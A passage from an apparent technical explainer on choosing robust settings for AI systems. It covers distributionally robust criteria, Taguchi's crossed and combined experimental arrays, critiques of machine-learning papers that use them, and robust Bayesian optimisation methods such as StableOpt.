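For each condition, the divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities. It is zero if nothing has changed. In the example, each backend has a reference probability of 25%. If backend 4's share rises to 40% and the others fall to 20% each, the divergence is 0.4 × ln 1.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.8, or about 0.054. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives 0.050, so the divergence isn't a true distance, and Kuhn and colleagues treat the two orders as defining different balls. The formula above puts the reference distribution second.

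The ball of radius *r* contains every *Q* for which KL(*Q*, *P*) is at most *r*. With a radius of 0.054, the lowest expected performance is about 79.2 for A, 81.8 for B and 80 for C, so B is the best choice. A is best only if the radius is below about 0.0045, and C is best above about 0.31. At 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, the ball contains every possible mix of the four backends, and the criterion is the same as worst-case performance.

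| Criterion | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 84 | 83 | 80 | A |
| Mean minus half a standard deviation | 77.0 | 81.2 | 80 | B |
| Mean of the worst half | 75 | 80.5 | 80 | B |
| Worst mean within a KL radius of 0.054 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 80 | B |
| Worst case | 60 | 77 | 80 | C |

A modest penalty on spread is roughly the same as protection against a small shift in probabilities. For a small radius *r*, the lowest expected performance in a Kullback-Leibler ball is roughly the mean minus √(2*r*) standard deviations. For template A and a radius of 0.054, this approximation gives 79.4, close to the exact value of 79.2.

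CVaR equals the worst-case average over a set of distributions, which contains every *Q* that multiplies the probability of each condition by at most 1/α. With a share of one half, a backend's probability can rise from 25% to at most 50%, so the least favourable distribution puts half the weight on each of the two worst backends and gives the average of the worst half. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, interpret this as the result for the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of all cases. The designer doesn't have to know who belongs to that subpopulation, whereas group-weighted training, which a later section covers, uses known groups.

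More generally, any coherent risk measure that meets a technical continuity condition equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. Coherence requires, among other things, that a setting at least as good as another in every condition never gets a worse score. The penalty on standard deviation breaks this rule, as templates C and D showed.

Duchi and Namkoong tested the distributional approach on digit recognition, using a relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They trained classifiers on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with up to 10% replaced by typewritten ones. The training data didn't mark which images were typewritten. At 10% typewritten, classifiers trained the ordinary way got 2.1% of typewritten test digits wrong, compared with 0.61% for those trained robustly. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The robust method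 did better on typewritten digits because it gave more weight to images with a high loss, many of which were typewritten.

### Choosing the size of the set

Engineering limits often define the uncertainty set. A chip has a rated temperature range, a component has a tolerance, and a company may support only certain versions of a backend. Engineers add a margin when they doubt that the limits cover everything. Ben-Tal and colleagues note that designers of railway bridges commonly make the bars 30 to 50% thicker than the calculation requires, and that enlarging the uncertainty set has the same effect.

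Data can suggest the radius of a ball. If a company's logs show that the mix of four backends once moved from 25% each to 40% for one and 20% for each of the others, a radius below 0.054 would have excluded that shift. The largest shift in the logs is a sensible minimum for the radius, although later shifts could be larger.

Duchi and Namkoong tested two rules of thumb for choosing the radius. In the first, the developer sorts the training examples by the value to be predicted, splits them into five equal groups, and holds back a fifth of each. The developer then trains a model with each candidate radius on the remaining data and keeps the radius whose model does best on its worst held-back group. The second rule uses a small extra dataset from a population known to be harder than average. In simulations, both rules improved results for the rare group but made average results moderately worse.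 In one simulation, 100 extra examples were enough even though they came from a group quite unlike the rare one. Duchi and Namkoong say that these rules carry no formal guarantee beyond the chosen ball, and they regard the right choice of radius as an open question.

The right radius for the ball also depends on its purpose. The radius should shrink as the data grow if the only worry is that a limited sample has given slightly wrong probabilities, but it should stay fixed if conditions may change. A million requests from last month describe last month's traffic very precisely, but they don't show how different next month's will be.

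A designer can also choose the set's size from a probability. If the set contains 95% of the conditions that will occur, a design that works throughout the set fails at most 5% of the time. Ben-Tal and colleagues call this approach naive, because much smaller sets can often give the same guarantee. When there are many independent errors, some usually cancel out, so a design can work in conditions outside the set. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) also describe guarantees that a designer can calculate in advance from the set's structure and size. Conformal calibration, which a later section explains, chooses the set's size from measured errors.

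A set that is too small can make an apparently optimal design useless. Ben-Tal and colleagues show this with PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a weighted sum of the variables to be at least 23.4. Many of its coefficients, such as −15.79081, look like measurements and are unlikely to be accurate beyond three or four digits. If they are wrong by up to 0.1%, the sum can, in the worst case, fall short by 450% of the required value. Random errors of the same size broke the constraint in half of 1,000 trials, and by more than 150% of the required value in 18% of trials.

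The ordinary solution was fragile because it met the constraint exactly. Optimisers often do this, since any slack would worsen the objective. PILOT4 was an extreme case but not the only one. In 13 of 90 problems from the same library, errors of 0.01% violated some constraint by more than 50%.

Among other problems, a set that is too large lowers performance under ordinary conditions. It can also lower performance on difficult cases. Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers to recognise 120 breeds of dog, using sets of increasing radius. Accuracy on the breeds that the ordinary classifier did worst on improved up to a radius of 10 and then declined. They suspect that the larger sets were too conservative.

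An implausible member of the set can also change the choice. Suppose the example included a fifth backend, an obsolete one that no customer uses, on which A scores 50, B scores 40 and C scores 10. The worst-case criterion would then pick A, which has the lowest worst-case score on the backends that customers use. Enlarging a set therefore doesn't always produce a more cautious choice.

Larger sets also require more data, because their results depend more on rare events, which the developer has to observe before learning from them. In the family of divergences that Duchi and Namkoong analyse, an index *k* (unrelated to the penalty above) controls the size of the set, and a smaller *k* gives a larger set. With *n* examples, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(−1/2) if *k* is 2, but only *n*^(−1/3) if *k* is 1.5. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data when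 *k* is 2 and eight times as much when *k* is 1.5.

### Are worst-case designs too cautious?

Kuhn and colleagues say that worst-case optimisation can be "overly conservative" because it treats every condition in the set alike and is based only on the worst. For example, it leads to choosing C over B, even though C is three points better on one backend and four to six points worse on the other three. If the four backends are equally likely, most customers would be better off with B.

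Robustness can require only a small sacrifice in performance. For every problem in the library that contains PILOT4, protection against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1%. The ordinary optimum was fragile, but slightly worse solutions nearby were not. This is good evidence that the sacrifice is often small for linear programs with small errors in their coefficients. It doesn't show the same for language models, whose conditions can differ far more. In the invented example, choosing C over A lowers average performance by four points.

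*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) describes a way to sacrifice less performance for robustness by adjusting how conservative the solution is. The method, now known as the *budget of uncertainty*, assumes that only a limited number of uncertain quantities will take their worst values together. Suppose ten noise factors can each lower performance by two points. A box-shaped set requires the design to allow for a loss of 20 points, while a budget of three factors reduces that to 6. If each factor is at its worst 10% of the time, independently of the others, more than three will coincide only about 1.3% of the time. The budget can range from zero, which gives the ordinary optimum, to ten, which gives the full worst case.

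The calculation depends heavily on the factors varying independently, which they often don't in AI systems. When a customer moves a model to another host, the chip, precision, batch size and backend may all change at once. For example, several faults appeared in Kimi K2's move to vLLM. A budget should therefore count causes, such as a change of host, rather than every factor the change affects.

Ben-Tal and colleagues also defend caution. They accept that methods based on probabilities are less conservative, but only if the uncertainty is really random, the designer can identify its distribution, and a guarantee that holds most of the time is good enough. Often these conditions don't hold. A particular customer's backend, for instance, is fixed but unknown to the developer. They also point out that probabilities must add up to one, so a designer who gives extra weight to a dangerous condition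 has to take weight away from others, whereas a designer can enlarge an uncertainty set without removing anything from it.

Kuhn and colleagues add some support from psychology. In the Ellsberg paradox, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one with an unknown mixture. Many choose the known urn even though the other may offer equal or better odds. This aversion to unknown probabilities is common, but that doesn't establish that a company should act on it when choosing for its customers.

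The objection to designing for the worst case is stronger when the designer has fairly reliable probabilities, as a company that logs its own traffic does. The worst case ignores that information, so a tail average or a moderately sized uncertainty ball is probably better. When a single failure is intolerable, or nobody can estimate the probabilities, the worst case over a carefully chosen set is easier to defend. A calibrated set helps in both situations because the designer can say which evidence determined its size.

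### Conditions outside the set

All five criteria use only the conditions the designer includes. Template C scores 80 on each of four backends but could score zero on a fifth. Ben-Tal and colleagues state this limit as an assumption of their method, under which the decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the data lie within the uncertainty set.

A Kullback-Leibler ball of any finite radius contains only reweightings of conditions already in the reference distribution *P*. If *Q* gives any probability to a condition that has zero probability under *P*, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Duchi and Namkoong's experiment with digits illustrates this. When the training images included no typewritten digits, robust training barely reduced the error on them, from 17.35% to 16.78%, and for the digit 6 the error rose from 35.63% to 38.39%.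 With six typewritten examples of each digit in the training set, robust training reduced the overall error from 12.14% to 10.40%.

Wasserstein balls can include conditions that nobody has tested. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far, so a distribution that includes a slightly hotter chip is close to the reference even if there are no data at that temperature. Duchi and Namkoong warned in 2018 that such balls were hard to compute with except in restricted cases. Researchers have since made the computation practical in more cases, and *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) addresses risk measures that are harder to optimise than an average. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops approximations for sets that combine several kinds of ball. All of these sets still exclude distributions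 beyond some boundary, and a Wasserstein ball also requires the designer to specify how far apart two conditions are.

Ben-Tal and colleagues describe an extension that limits how quickly performance may deteriorate outside the set. In terms of performance, it requires:

*f*(*x*, *z*) ≥ *t* − *s* · dist(*z*, *U*)

*t* is the guaranteed performance inside *U*, and *s* is the loss allowed per unit of distance from *U*. If *t* is 80 and *s* is two points per degree, a system must score at least 60 when its chip is ten degrees above the rated range. This criterion suits temperatures and voltages, where a small departure from the range usually has a small effect.

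Software faults are harder to treat this way because there is no obvious distance between a correct prompt template and a faulty one. Counting changed characters would be a poor guide, since the marker that vLLM left out of Kimi K2's prompts would count as a tiny change.

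## Choosing settings with designed experiments

The criteria in the previous section all start from a table of scores, one for each setting under each condition. Filling in that table can take far too long. *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* gives the example of a program with ten options, each with four possible values. At half an hour per measurement, testing every combination under just one set of conditions would take almost sixty years.

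Designed experiments avoid this by testing a small, balanced selection of combinations. Taguchi's version, *robust parameter design*, deliberately varies the noise factors in the same experiment. The procedure appears in ISO's *Applications of statistical and related methods to new technology and product development* (2014), a standard that covers software and services as well as manufactured goods.

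### Crossing settings with noise conditions

The designer first decides what the system should do and how to measure it, then lists the settings and noise factors and chooses a few values, or *levels*, of each. ISO recommends a wide range of levels for the settings, since the best value may lie far from current practice.

The *inner array* is a table of the combinations of settings to test, one per row. The *outer array* is a similar table of noise conditions. The designer tests every combination in the inner array under every condition in the outer array, an arrangement statisticians call a *crossed array*.

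Four settings with three levels each have 81 possible combinations, but a standard inner array called L9 includes only nine. It is an *orthogonal array*, meaning that for any two settings, every pair of levels occurs equally often. For example, each level of the first setting appears in three rows, and across those rows every other setting takes each of its levels once. The designer can judge that level by averaging the three results, because the effects of the other settings cancel out, provided that the settings don't interact.

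Testing nine rows of settings under four noise conditions takes 9 × 4 = 36 runs. ISO's example crosses 18 rows with 12 conditions, for 216 runs. For physical tests, ISO recommends merging the noise factors into one compound factor. The designer might group the levels likely to lower the result into one condition and those likely to raise it into another, so nine rows would need only 18 runs. This requires knowing whether each factor raises or lowers the result. Engineers often know this for heat or wear, but it is harder to predict for a language model, as Pape and colleagues found with prefix caching.

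*Taguchi Method for Off-Line Quality Control* (Ben-Gal and Dror, 2016) reproduces the results of a crossed-array experiment by Byrne and S. Taguchi on nylon tubes for car engines. The engineers wanted to maximise the force needed to pull a tube off its connector. Their four settings were the tightness of the fit, the thickness of the connector's wall, the depth of insertion and the percentage of adhesive. The three noise factors were the time, temperature and humidity of the parts' conditioning before the test. Testing nine combinations of settings under eight noise conditions took 72 runs.

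Conditioning time mattered much more for some combinations than for others. Changing it from its first level to its second raised the average force from 18.2 to 24.3 for the ninth combination, but only from 19.4 to 20.3 for the seventh. This is an interaction between the settings and a noise factor, and robust parameter design depends on finding such interactions.

After the runs, the designer scores each row of the inner array on its results under all the noise conditions. Averaging these scores for each level of each setting lets the designer pick the best level of each. For the tubes, these were a medium fit, a medium wall, deep insertion and little adhesive, although the engineers used a thin wall to save money.

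The best levels often form a combination nobody has tested. ISO's last step is therefore a confirmation run, which compares the actual result for the chosen combination with the result the averages predict. A large discrepancy suggests that the settings interact, because the prediction assumes they don't.

### How an interaction reduces variation

Suppose a developer tests two prompt templates on two backends and gets these invented scores:

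| | Backend 1 | Backend 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 90 | 70 |
| Template 2 | 82 | 80 |

Let *x* be −1 for template 1 and +1 for template 2, and let *z* be −1 for backend 1 and +1 for backend 2. Four coefficients then describe the four scores exactly:

*f*(*x*, *z*) = 80.5 + 0.5*x* − 5.5*z* + 4.5*xz*

The first coefficient is the average of the four scores. The coefficient of *x*, *z* or *xz* is the average after changing the sign of every score for which that term is −1. For example, the interaction coefficient is (90 − 70 − 82 + 80) / 4 = 4.5.

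Collecting the terms in *z* gives a slope of −5.5 + 4.5*x*, which is −10 for template 1 and −1 for template 2. Moving from one backend to the other changes *z* by two units, so template 1 loses 20 points and template 2 loses only 2.

The developer can therefore reduce the variation from 20 points to 2 without controlling which backend customers use. The average also rises, from 80 to 81. If the interaction coefficient were zero, both templates would lose 11 points.

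The slope would be zero at *x* = 5.5 / 4.5, or about 1.22. A choice between two templates cannot be set to 1.22, but a numerical setting might be. The developer would need to test that value, since it lies outside the range of the experiment and the straight-line model may not hold there.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

Taguchi summarised each row of the inner array with a *signal-to-noise ratio*, measured in decibels. For *n* results *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the formula depends on the goal:

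- If larger results are better, the ratio is −10 log₁₀[(1/*n*) Σ 1/*y*ᵢ²].
- If smaller results are better, it is −10 log₁₀[(1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ²].
- If the result should hit a target, it is 10 log₁₀(*m*²/*s*²), where *m* is the mean and *s* the standard deviation.

A higher ratio is better in all three cases. ISO warns that only comparisons between ratios are meaningful, because the values depend on how severe the noise conditions are. With the first formula, template 1 has a ratio of 37.86 and template 2 has a ratio of 38.17, so template 2 is better.

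The third formula allows a two-step procedure. The designer first chooses the settings with the highest ratio, then moves the mean to the target with one setting that has little effect on the ratio. ISO compares this to recording a voice, since a listener can easily turn up a quiet recording but can't easily remove background noise. The procedure could work for the length of a chatbot's answers, since an instruction to write more or less may shift the average. It is less useful for accuracy, because there is no similar setting for adjusting it.

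Statisticians object that the ratios mix the average with the variation. Quality America, a vendor of quality-control products, calls the ratios "confusing and potentially misleading" and recommends analysing the average and the variation separately. It refers readers to a 1988 paper by the statistician George Box for the detailed argument.

A third invented template that scored 98 and 76 would have the highest ratio of the three, 38.58, even though its 22-point gap would also be the largest. The company might reasonably prefer this template for its average of 87. But ISO prescribes the ratio as a measure of robustness, which it defines as low variability under noise, and by that definition this template is the least robust of the three.

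The larger-is-better ratio mostly reflects the mean. When the standard deviation *s* is small compared with the mean *m*, the ratio is approximately:

20 log₁₀ *m* − 10 log₁₀(1 + 3*s*²/*m*²)

For template 1, the first term is 38.06 and the second subtracts only 0.20. Template 1 averages 80, and a template that scored 78.1 on both backends would get the same ratio. A 20-point gap between backends therefore lowers the ratio only as much as losing about two points of average performance would.

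The same thing happens with the nylon tubes. The ninth combination has a higher ratio than the fourth (26.15 against 25.90) because its average force is higher (21.2 against 20.1). But its standard deviation is also higher (3.7 against 2.4), and its weakest result is lower (16.1 against 17.4). An engineer who cared most about the weakest tube should choose the fourth combination over the ninth.

The target version has a related weakness, which is that raising the mean improves the ratio even if the standard deviation stays the same. The two-step procedure is easiest to justify when the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, because adjusting the mean then leaves the ratio unchanged.

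*Performance Measures Independent of Adjustment* (1987) explains that Taguchi's stated goal was to minimise the average squared deviation from the target, but in practice he chose settings by maximising signal-to-noise ratios. The average squared deviation equals the variance plus the squared distance between the mean and the target. A designer can calculate it directly and see how much each part contributes.

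### One array for settings and noise

Critics of crossed arrays also object to the number of runs they require. In 1990 Welch, Yu, Kang and Sacks proposed a *combined array*, which puts the settings and noise factors into one table and needn't include every pairing of the two. The designer fits a model, like the four-coefficient model above, to the individual results instead of first reducing each row to a ratio. *Economical experimentation methods for robust design* (Shoemaker, Tsui and Wu, 1991) developed the approach and pointed out that a crossed array uses runs to estimate many effects that are unlikely to matter.

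The 36-run experiment shows how many. Suppose it has four numerical settings with three levels each and two noise factors with two levels each. Borkowski, in *Optimal Linear-Quadratic Model Designs*, describes a common model for combined arrays, which for this experiment has 25 coefficients:

| Part of the model | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Overall level | 1 |
| Straight-line effect of each setting | 4 |
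| Curvature for each setting | 4 |
| Interactions between settings | 6 |
| Straight-line effect of each noise factor | 2 |
| Interactions between a setting and a noise factor | 8 |

A combined array could therefore have as few as 25 runs, although a few more would help estimate random error. The crossed array can estimate 36 coefficients, but only 19 of them are in this model. The other 17 describe more complicated effects, such as a setting's interaction with both noise factors at once. Despite its extra runs, the crossed array can't separate the six interactions between settings, because L9 omits too many combinations.

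Those missing interactions can lead to a wrong choice. In the smallest case, a designer tests three two-level settings in four runs, and the third setting is at its high level only when the first two match. If the system works better when the first two match, the improvement will appear in the averages as an effect of the third setting. Ben-Gal and Dror list this inability to sort out interactions among the main criticisms of Taguchi's arrays. The problem matters for neural networks because their settings often interact. For example, the best learning rate can change with the batch size.

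*An Overview of Taguchi Method and Newly Developed Statistical Methods* adds that a combined array gives the designer more freedom to choose which effects to estimate. The fitted model can also predict results for untested settings. If the noise factors *z*ⱼ vary independently, with mean zero and standard deviations σⱼ, the variance they cause at setting *x* is:

Σ (slope in *z*ⱼ at *x*)² σⱼ²

In the two-template example, σ is 1 if the backends are equally likely, so the standard deviation is 10 for template 1 and 1 for template 2. If customers later move from one backend to the other, the developer can recalculate the mean and variance without testing again.

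The accuracy of these predictions depends on the model. A model that assumes noise factors have linear effects would fail to predict a fault that appears only at certain batch sizes, like the compiler fault that affected Claude. A crossed array might also fail to reveal it, but if one of the array's noise conditions triggered the fault, the designer would see which settings failed under that condition.

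Statisticians still disagreed about Taguchi's methods in 1992, when *Technometrics* published a long panel discussion edited by Vijay Nair. Later simulations gave Taguchi's approach some support. Researchers generated artificial systems from a probability model of the typical sizes of effects and interactions, then tried the competing methods on them. In the scenarios they studied, crossed arrays led to better settings than combined arrays, and signal-to-noise ratios generally did better than fitted response models. These results depend on how closely the artificial systems resemble real ones, but they are a good reason not to dismiss crossed arrays merely because they look wasteful.

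The waste also matters less when the noise acts after training. Crossing nine training configurations with four backends requires 36 evaluations but only nine training runs, and training usually takes most of the compute. However, the four scores from each trained model share the same random variation from training, so they are less informative than scores from four separately trained models. If the noise acts during training, as a random seed does, each pairing needs its own training run, and a combined array can save much more.

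Neither kind of array guarantees that the noise conditions are realistic. Ben-Gal and Dror question whether a highly systematic outer array can represent noise factors, which by definition behave unsystematically. For instance, an outer array usually gives each condition equal weight, even if one is rare in use. A designer who knows how often each condition occurs can correct for this by weighting the results.

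### Taguchi's name in machine learning

Several machine-learning papers apply Taguchi's arrays to neural networks. Three papers on image classifiers use an inner array but no outer array, which reduces the number of runs needed for ordinary tuning but doesn't test whether the settings work well under different conditions.

Wang and Jiang (2022), in *Optimal Hyperparameters and Structure Setting of Multi-Objective Robust CNN Systems*, tuned a ResNet network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the share of the data used, the number of layers and the batch size. Four levels of each setting give 1,024 combinations, and they ran 16 of them. For each setting, they then picked the level with the lowest average training error.

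The resulting combination was not among the 16 original runs. It got 5.83% of the test images wrong, compared with 6.59% for the best of those runs and 6.43% for the 110-layer network in the paper that introduced ResNet. This is a good result for so few runs, though the array may account for only part of it. The combination used the most passes, all the data and the most layers, which many practitioners would have guessed without an experiment.

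Wang and Jiang describe their system as robust because the chosen settings did best on both the training images and the test images. Both sets come from the same collection, and the experiment did not vary any noise factor, so "robust" in their title does not refer to deployment conditions.

In *Six Sigma for Neural Networks*, Kodathala (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish video frames of active boxing from frames of the breaks between rounds. The experiment had eight settings with two levels each, including image size, colour and learning rate, and tested 12 of the 256 possible combinations. Kodathala calculated the signal-to-noise ratio for each combination from a single result, *y*. The larger-is-better formula then reduces to 20 log₁₀ *y*, which is the score on another scale and contains no information about variation.

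The confirmation runs went less well than the paper suggests. When Kodathala scored combinations by the average of training and validation accuracy, the method predicted an impossible 117% for the best one, which actually scored 88.7%. The paper's final recommendation, based on a score that also includes the loss, reached 86.25% accuracy on the validation frames. One of the original 12 combinations had reached 89.03%, so on this measure the analysis did worse than keeping the best of those.

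The evaluation may also have been faulty. Half the validation frames showed boxing and half showed breaks, so a classifier that always gave the same answer should have scored 50%. Yet two of the 12 combinations scored 0%, and another scored 100% after reaching only 56% in training. The paper names the learning rate as the most influential setting, but with so few runs, its statistical tests showed no clearly significant effect for any setting.

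Kaur, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Taguchi based Design of Sequential Convolution Neural Network*, came closer to Taguchi's idea. They trained a network to spot defective metal nuts, and named the object's size and its distance from the camera as noise. But their 16 runs produced one validation accuracy for each combination of settings, rather than one for each size or distance. The final network scored 96.3%, but on only about 53 held-out images (a fifth of their 264), so it made about two mistakes.

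The DC-Directory case study in *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* applied more of Taguchi's method, but to a directory server rather than a neural network. It measured configurations repeatedly, so the signal-to-noise ratio could reflect real variation in performance. A second phase tested the predicted best configuration and others close to it. The thesis found the approach useful for modelling and configuring the server.

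Kodathala's boxing data could have supported a proper crossed array with little extra work. The videos came from five camera angles, but the analysis pooled them. Scoring each of the 12 trained networks separately on each angle would have given 60 results without further training and shown which settings kept the classifier accurate when the camera angle changed.

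## Searching for stable settings one trial at a time

Taguchi's arrays fix every trial before the experiment begins, so a setting that does badly in early runs stays in the plan until the end. *Bayesian optimisation* uses the results of earlier trials to choose each new one, which suits problems where every trial is slow or expensive. The ordinary version searches for the highest score, but researchers have adapted it to search for settings whose scores stay high when conditions change.

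### Predicting untested settings

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested setting and attaches an error bar to the prediction. It assumes that similar settings have similar scores. A formula called the *kernel* specifies how closely two scores are correlated. A common choice is:

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−*d*² / 2ℓ²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two settings, and ℓ, the length scale, controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

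Suppose a developer expects scores to average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, and the first trial scores 90 with no measurement error. At a setting one length scale away, the correlation is 0.61, so the predicted score is 70 + 0.61 × 20, or about 82, with a standard deviation of 8. At a setting two length scales away, the correlation is 0.14 and the predicted score is about 73, with a standard deviation of 9.9, so the trial provides almost no information about that setting.

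With several trials, let **y** be the list of results (measured from the expected average), *K* the table of kernel values between tested settings, **k** the kernel values between the new setting and each tested one, and σ² the variance of the measurement error. The prediction is then:

mean = **k**ᵀ(*K* + σ²*I*)⁻¹**y**

variance = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(*K* + σ²*I*)⁻¹**k**

A rule called an *acquisition function* picks the next trial. One well-known rule, GP-UCB, picks the setting with the highest upper bound, which is the prediction plus a multiple of its standard deviation. With a multiple of two, the upper bound in the example is 90 at the tested setting, about 98 one length scale away and about 92 two length scales away. So the next trial would be near the successful one without repeating it. Another rule, *expected improvement*, picks the setting with the largest expected gain over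 the best score so far.

### Why the search can settle on a narrow peak

Imagine six neighbouring values of a setting that score 0.20, 0.95, 0.30, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.70. The developer can choose any of the middle four, but the setting may slip one place in either direction during use. The second value scores highest, but the score drops to 0.20 if the setting slips to the left. With the fifth value, the score stays at 0.70 or above even if the setting slips.

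Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would settle on the second value. The search has the wrong goal, so more trials wouldn't help. They would only confirm that this value scores 0.95.

### StableOpt

Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced a method called StableOpt that searches for the best worst case. They describe an adversary who chooses the slip, but the mathematics is the same for natural slips if the designer wants protection against the worst of them. StableOpt uses both an upper bound (ucb) and a lower bound (lcb) on each score, and repeats three steps:

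1. For each setting, find the lowest upper bound among the places it could slip to. Choose the setting for which this figure is highest: *x* = argmax over *x* of min over δ of ucb(*x* + δ).
2. Among the places that setting could slip to, test the one with the lowest lower bound: δ = argmin of lcb(*x* + δ).
3. Add the result to the data and recalculate the bounds.

Suppose that the developer in the example has tested the second and fifth values, and the bounds are now:

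| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Lower bound | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

GP-UCB would test the second value again. StableOpt first finds the lowest upper bound among the places each value could slip to. This is 0.60 for the second value, 0.65 for the third and fourth, and 0.77 for the fifth, so StableOpt chooses the fifth. It then tests the fourth, which has the lowest lower bound of the places the fifth could slip to. If that result narrows the fourth value's bounds to 0.68 and 0.72 and the other bounds hardly move, StableOpt tests the sixth value next.

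Testing the neighbour matters because repeated tests of the fifth value would reveal little about what happens after a slip. It also limits how far the fifth value can fall short of the best possible guarantee. Once the sixth value's bounds have also narrowed to 0.68 and 0.72, no setting can guarantee more than 0.72 and the fifth guarantees at least 0.68, so the shortfall is at most 0.04. At the end, StableOpt reports whichever of its chosen settings has the highest worst-case lower bound.

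Bogunovic and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. Let η be the shortfall from the best possible worst case that the developer will accept. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the reported setting is within η after *T* trials if:

*T* / (β_*T* γ_*T*) ≥ *C* / η²

The quantity γ_*T* is the most information that *T* trials could provide about the scores, β_*T* controls the width of the error bars, and *C* depends only on the measurement error. For the kernel above, the number of trials the theorem requires grows roughly as (1/η²)(ln 1/η)^(2*p*), where *p* is the number of settings. Bogunovic and colleagues also prove that no method can always succeed with fewer than about (1/η²)(ln 1/η)^(*p*/2) trials. Halving the shortfall therefore takes at least about four times as many trials.

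The theorem assumes that the kernel is correct, that the scores vary smoothly enough under it, that measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a known variance, and that the designer knows how far the setting can slip. The researchers found the theoretical error bars too wide to be practical, so in their experiments they set them at two standard deviations, which the guarantee doesn't strictly cover.

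Their clearest experiment uses a polynomial with two inputs. Its highest value is 20.82, but a slip of up to 0.5 in the inputs can reduce that to −22.34. Under the same slips, the most robust point never falls below −4.33. Over 100 trials, StableOpt did much better than four alternatives, which ended up close to the ordinary peak. However, putting the robust point into the polynomial gives only about 0.8 when nothing slips, far below the peak of 20.82. The comparison was easier than a real search because the researchers used 500 additional points to fit the kernel before starting.

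### An imprecise setting or a separate noise factor

In these examples, the setting used differs from the one chosen. This can happen in AI too, as when Azure's old version of vLLM ran requests for "high" reasoning effort at "medium". More often, the setting stays fixed and something else varies, such as the backend. The search then has to model *f*(*x*, θ), with the setting *x* and the noise factor θ as separate inputs, and each trial tests one pair of values.

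StableOpt chooses the setting whose upper bound is highest under its least favourable condition, then tests that setting under the condition with the lowest lower bound. Bogunovic and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that had to push an object without knowing which of two targets was correct. Averaged over 30 pairs of targets, StableOpt did better than the alternatives except in some of the earliest trials.

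Three later methods differ in what varies and in whether they aim for the best average or the best worst case.

| Method | What varies | Goal | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableOpt | the setting or a noise factor | worst case | the possible slips or conditions |
| Noisy-input entropy search | the setting | average | how likely each slip is |
| Robust entropy search | a noise factor | worst case | the possible conditions |
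| Targeted variance reduction | a noise factor | average | how likely each condition is |

Noisy-input entropy search maximises the average score when the settings are subject to random error. A single trial can't measure that average. But if the score is modelled as a Gaussian process, the average is also a Gaussian process, so ordinary trials can be used to predict it with error bars. The method picks the trial expected to give the most information about the highest achievable average. Fröhlich, Klenske and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy-Input Entropy Search for Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization*, tested it on a simulated spacecraft that uses the gravity of planets to reach its destination. The settings were the launch speed and angle, and the angle's random error had a standard deviation of three degrees. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation found the best trajectory after 10 to 15 trials,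 but that trajectory was sensitive to the angle. The new method's shortfall from the best average was almost two orders of magnitude smaller than that of ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

Robust entropy search also picks informative trials, but it looks for the worst condition for each setting, the score under that condition, and the best worst-case score overall. Weichert and colleagues used it to calibrate a simulation of a sheet-metal press, looking for one friction value that kept the simulation close to real measurements at three clamping forces. Each run took about 12 minutes on 16 processor cores. After ten trials, robust entropy search found a setting with a considerably better worst case than the one found by the expected improvement method, which isn't designed to optimize the worst case.

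The comparison with StableOpt on artificial functions is more informative. Robust entropy search typically did better on nearly all of them, but StableOpt's luckiest runs were often better. StableOpt's runs varied because it sometimes concentrated early on the right region and sometimes on the wrong one. Its results also depended on how wide the user made the error bars.

Targeted variance reduction scores each possible trial by multiplying how much the trial would reduce uncertainty about a setting's average by the probability that the setting beats the current best. It scores the setting and the noise condition together, so it can exploit interactions between them. *Targeted Variance Reduction* applies the method to a simulated car brake. The settings were three properties of the disc's material, the noise factors were the car's initial speed and the braking time, and the goal was the lowest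 average peak temperature. With 20 initial runs and 80 chosen one at a time, the method reached lower temperatures than four alternatives, especially in the early trials.

In all four studies, the researchers chose the tests for their own method, and it performed best. Choosing between the methods by which conditions vary and which goal matters is therefore safer than relying on the reported margins.

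### When nobody knows how large the slip will be

StableOpt needs to know how far a setting can slip, which designers often don't. An alternative is to fix the lowest acceptable score, τ, and find the setting that tolerates the largest slip ε before its score falls below τ:

maximise ε such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≥ τ for every slip δ no larger than ε

With τ at 0.65, the fifth value in the earlier example tolerates a slip of one place and the second tolerates none. This approach is called *robust satisficing*. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers this version and several related ones. Its algorithms, which it tests on a simulator of diabetes management, assume that slips also occur during the trials. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) assumes that trials are accurate and slips occur only in use, which is closer to a developer's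 test bench. It reports that adding artificial slips to the trials gave much worse results, even when their maximum size was correct.

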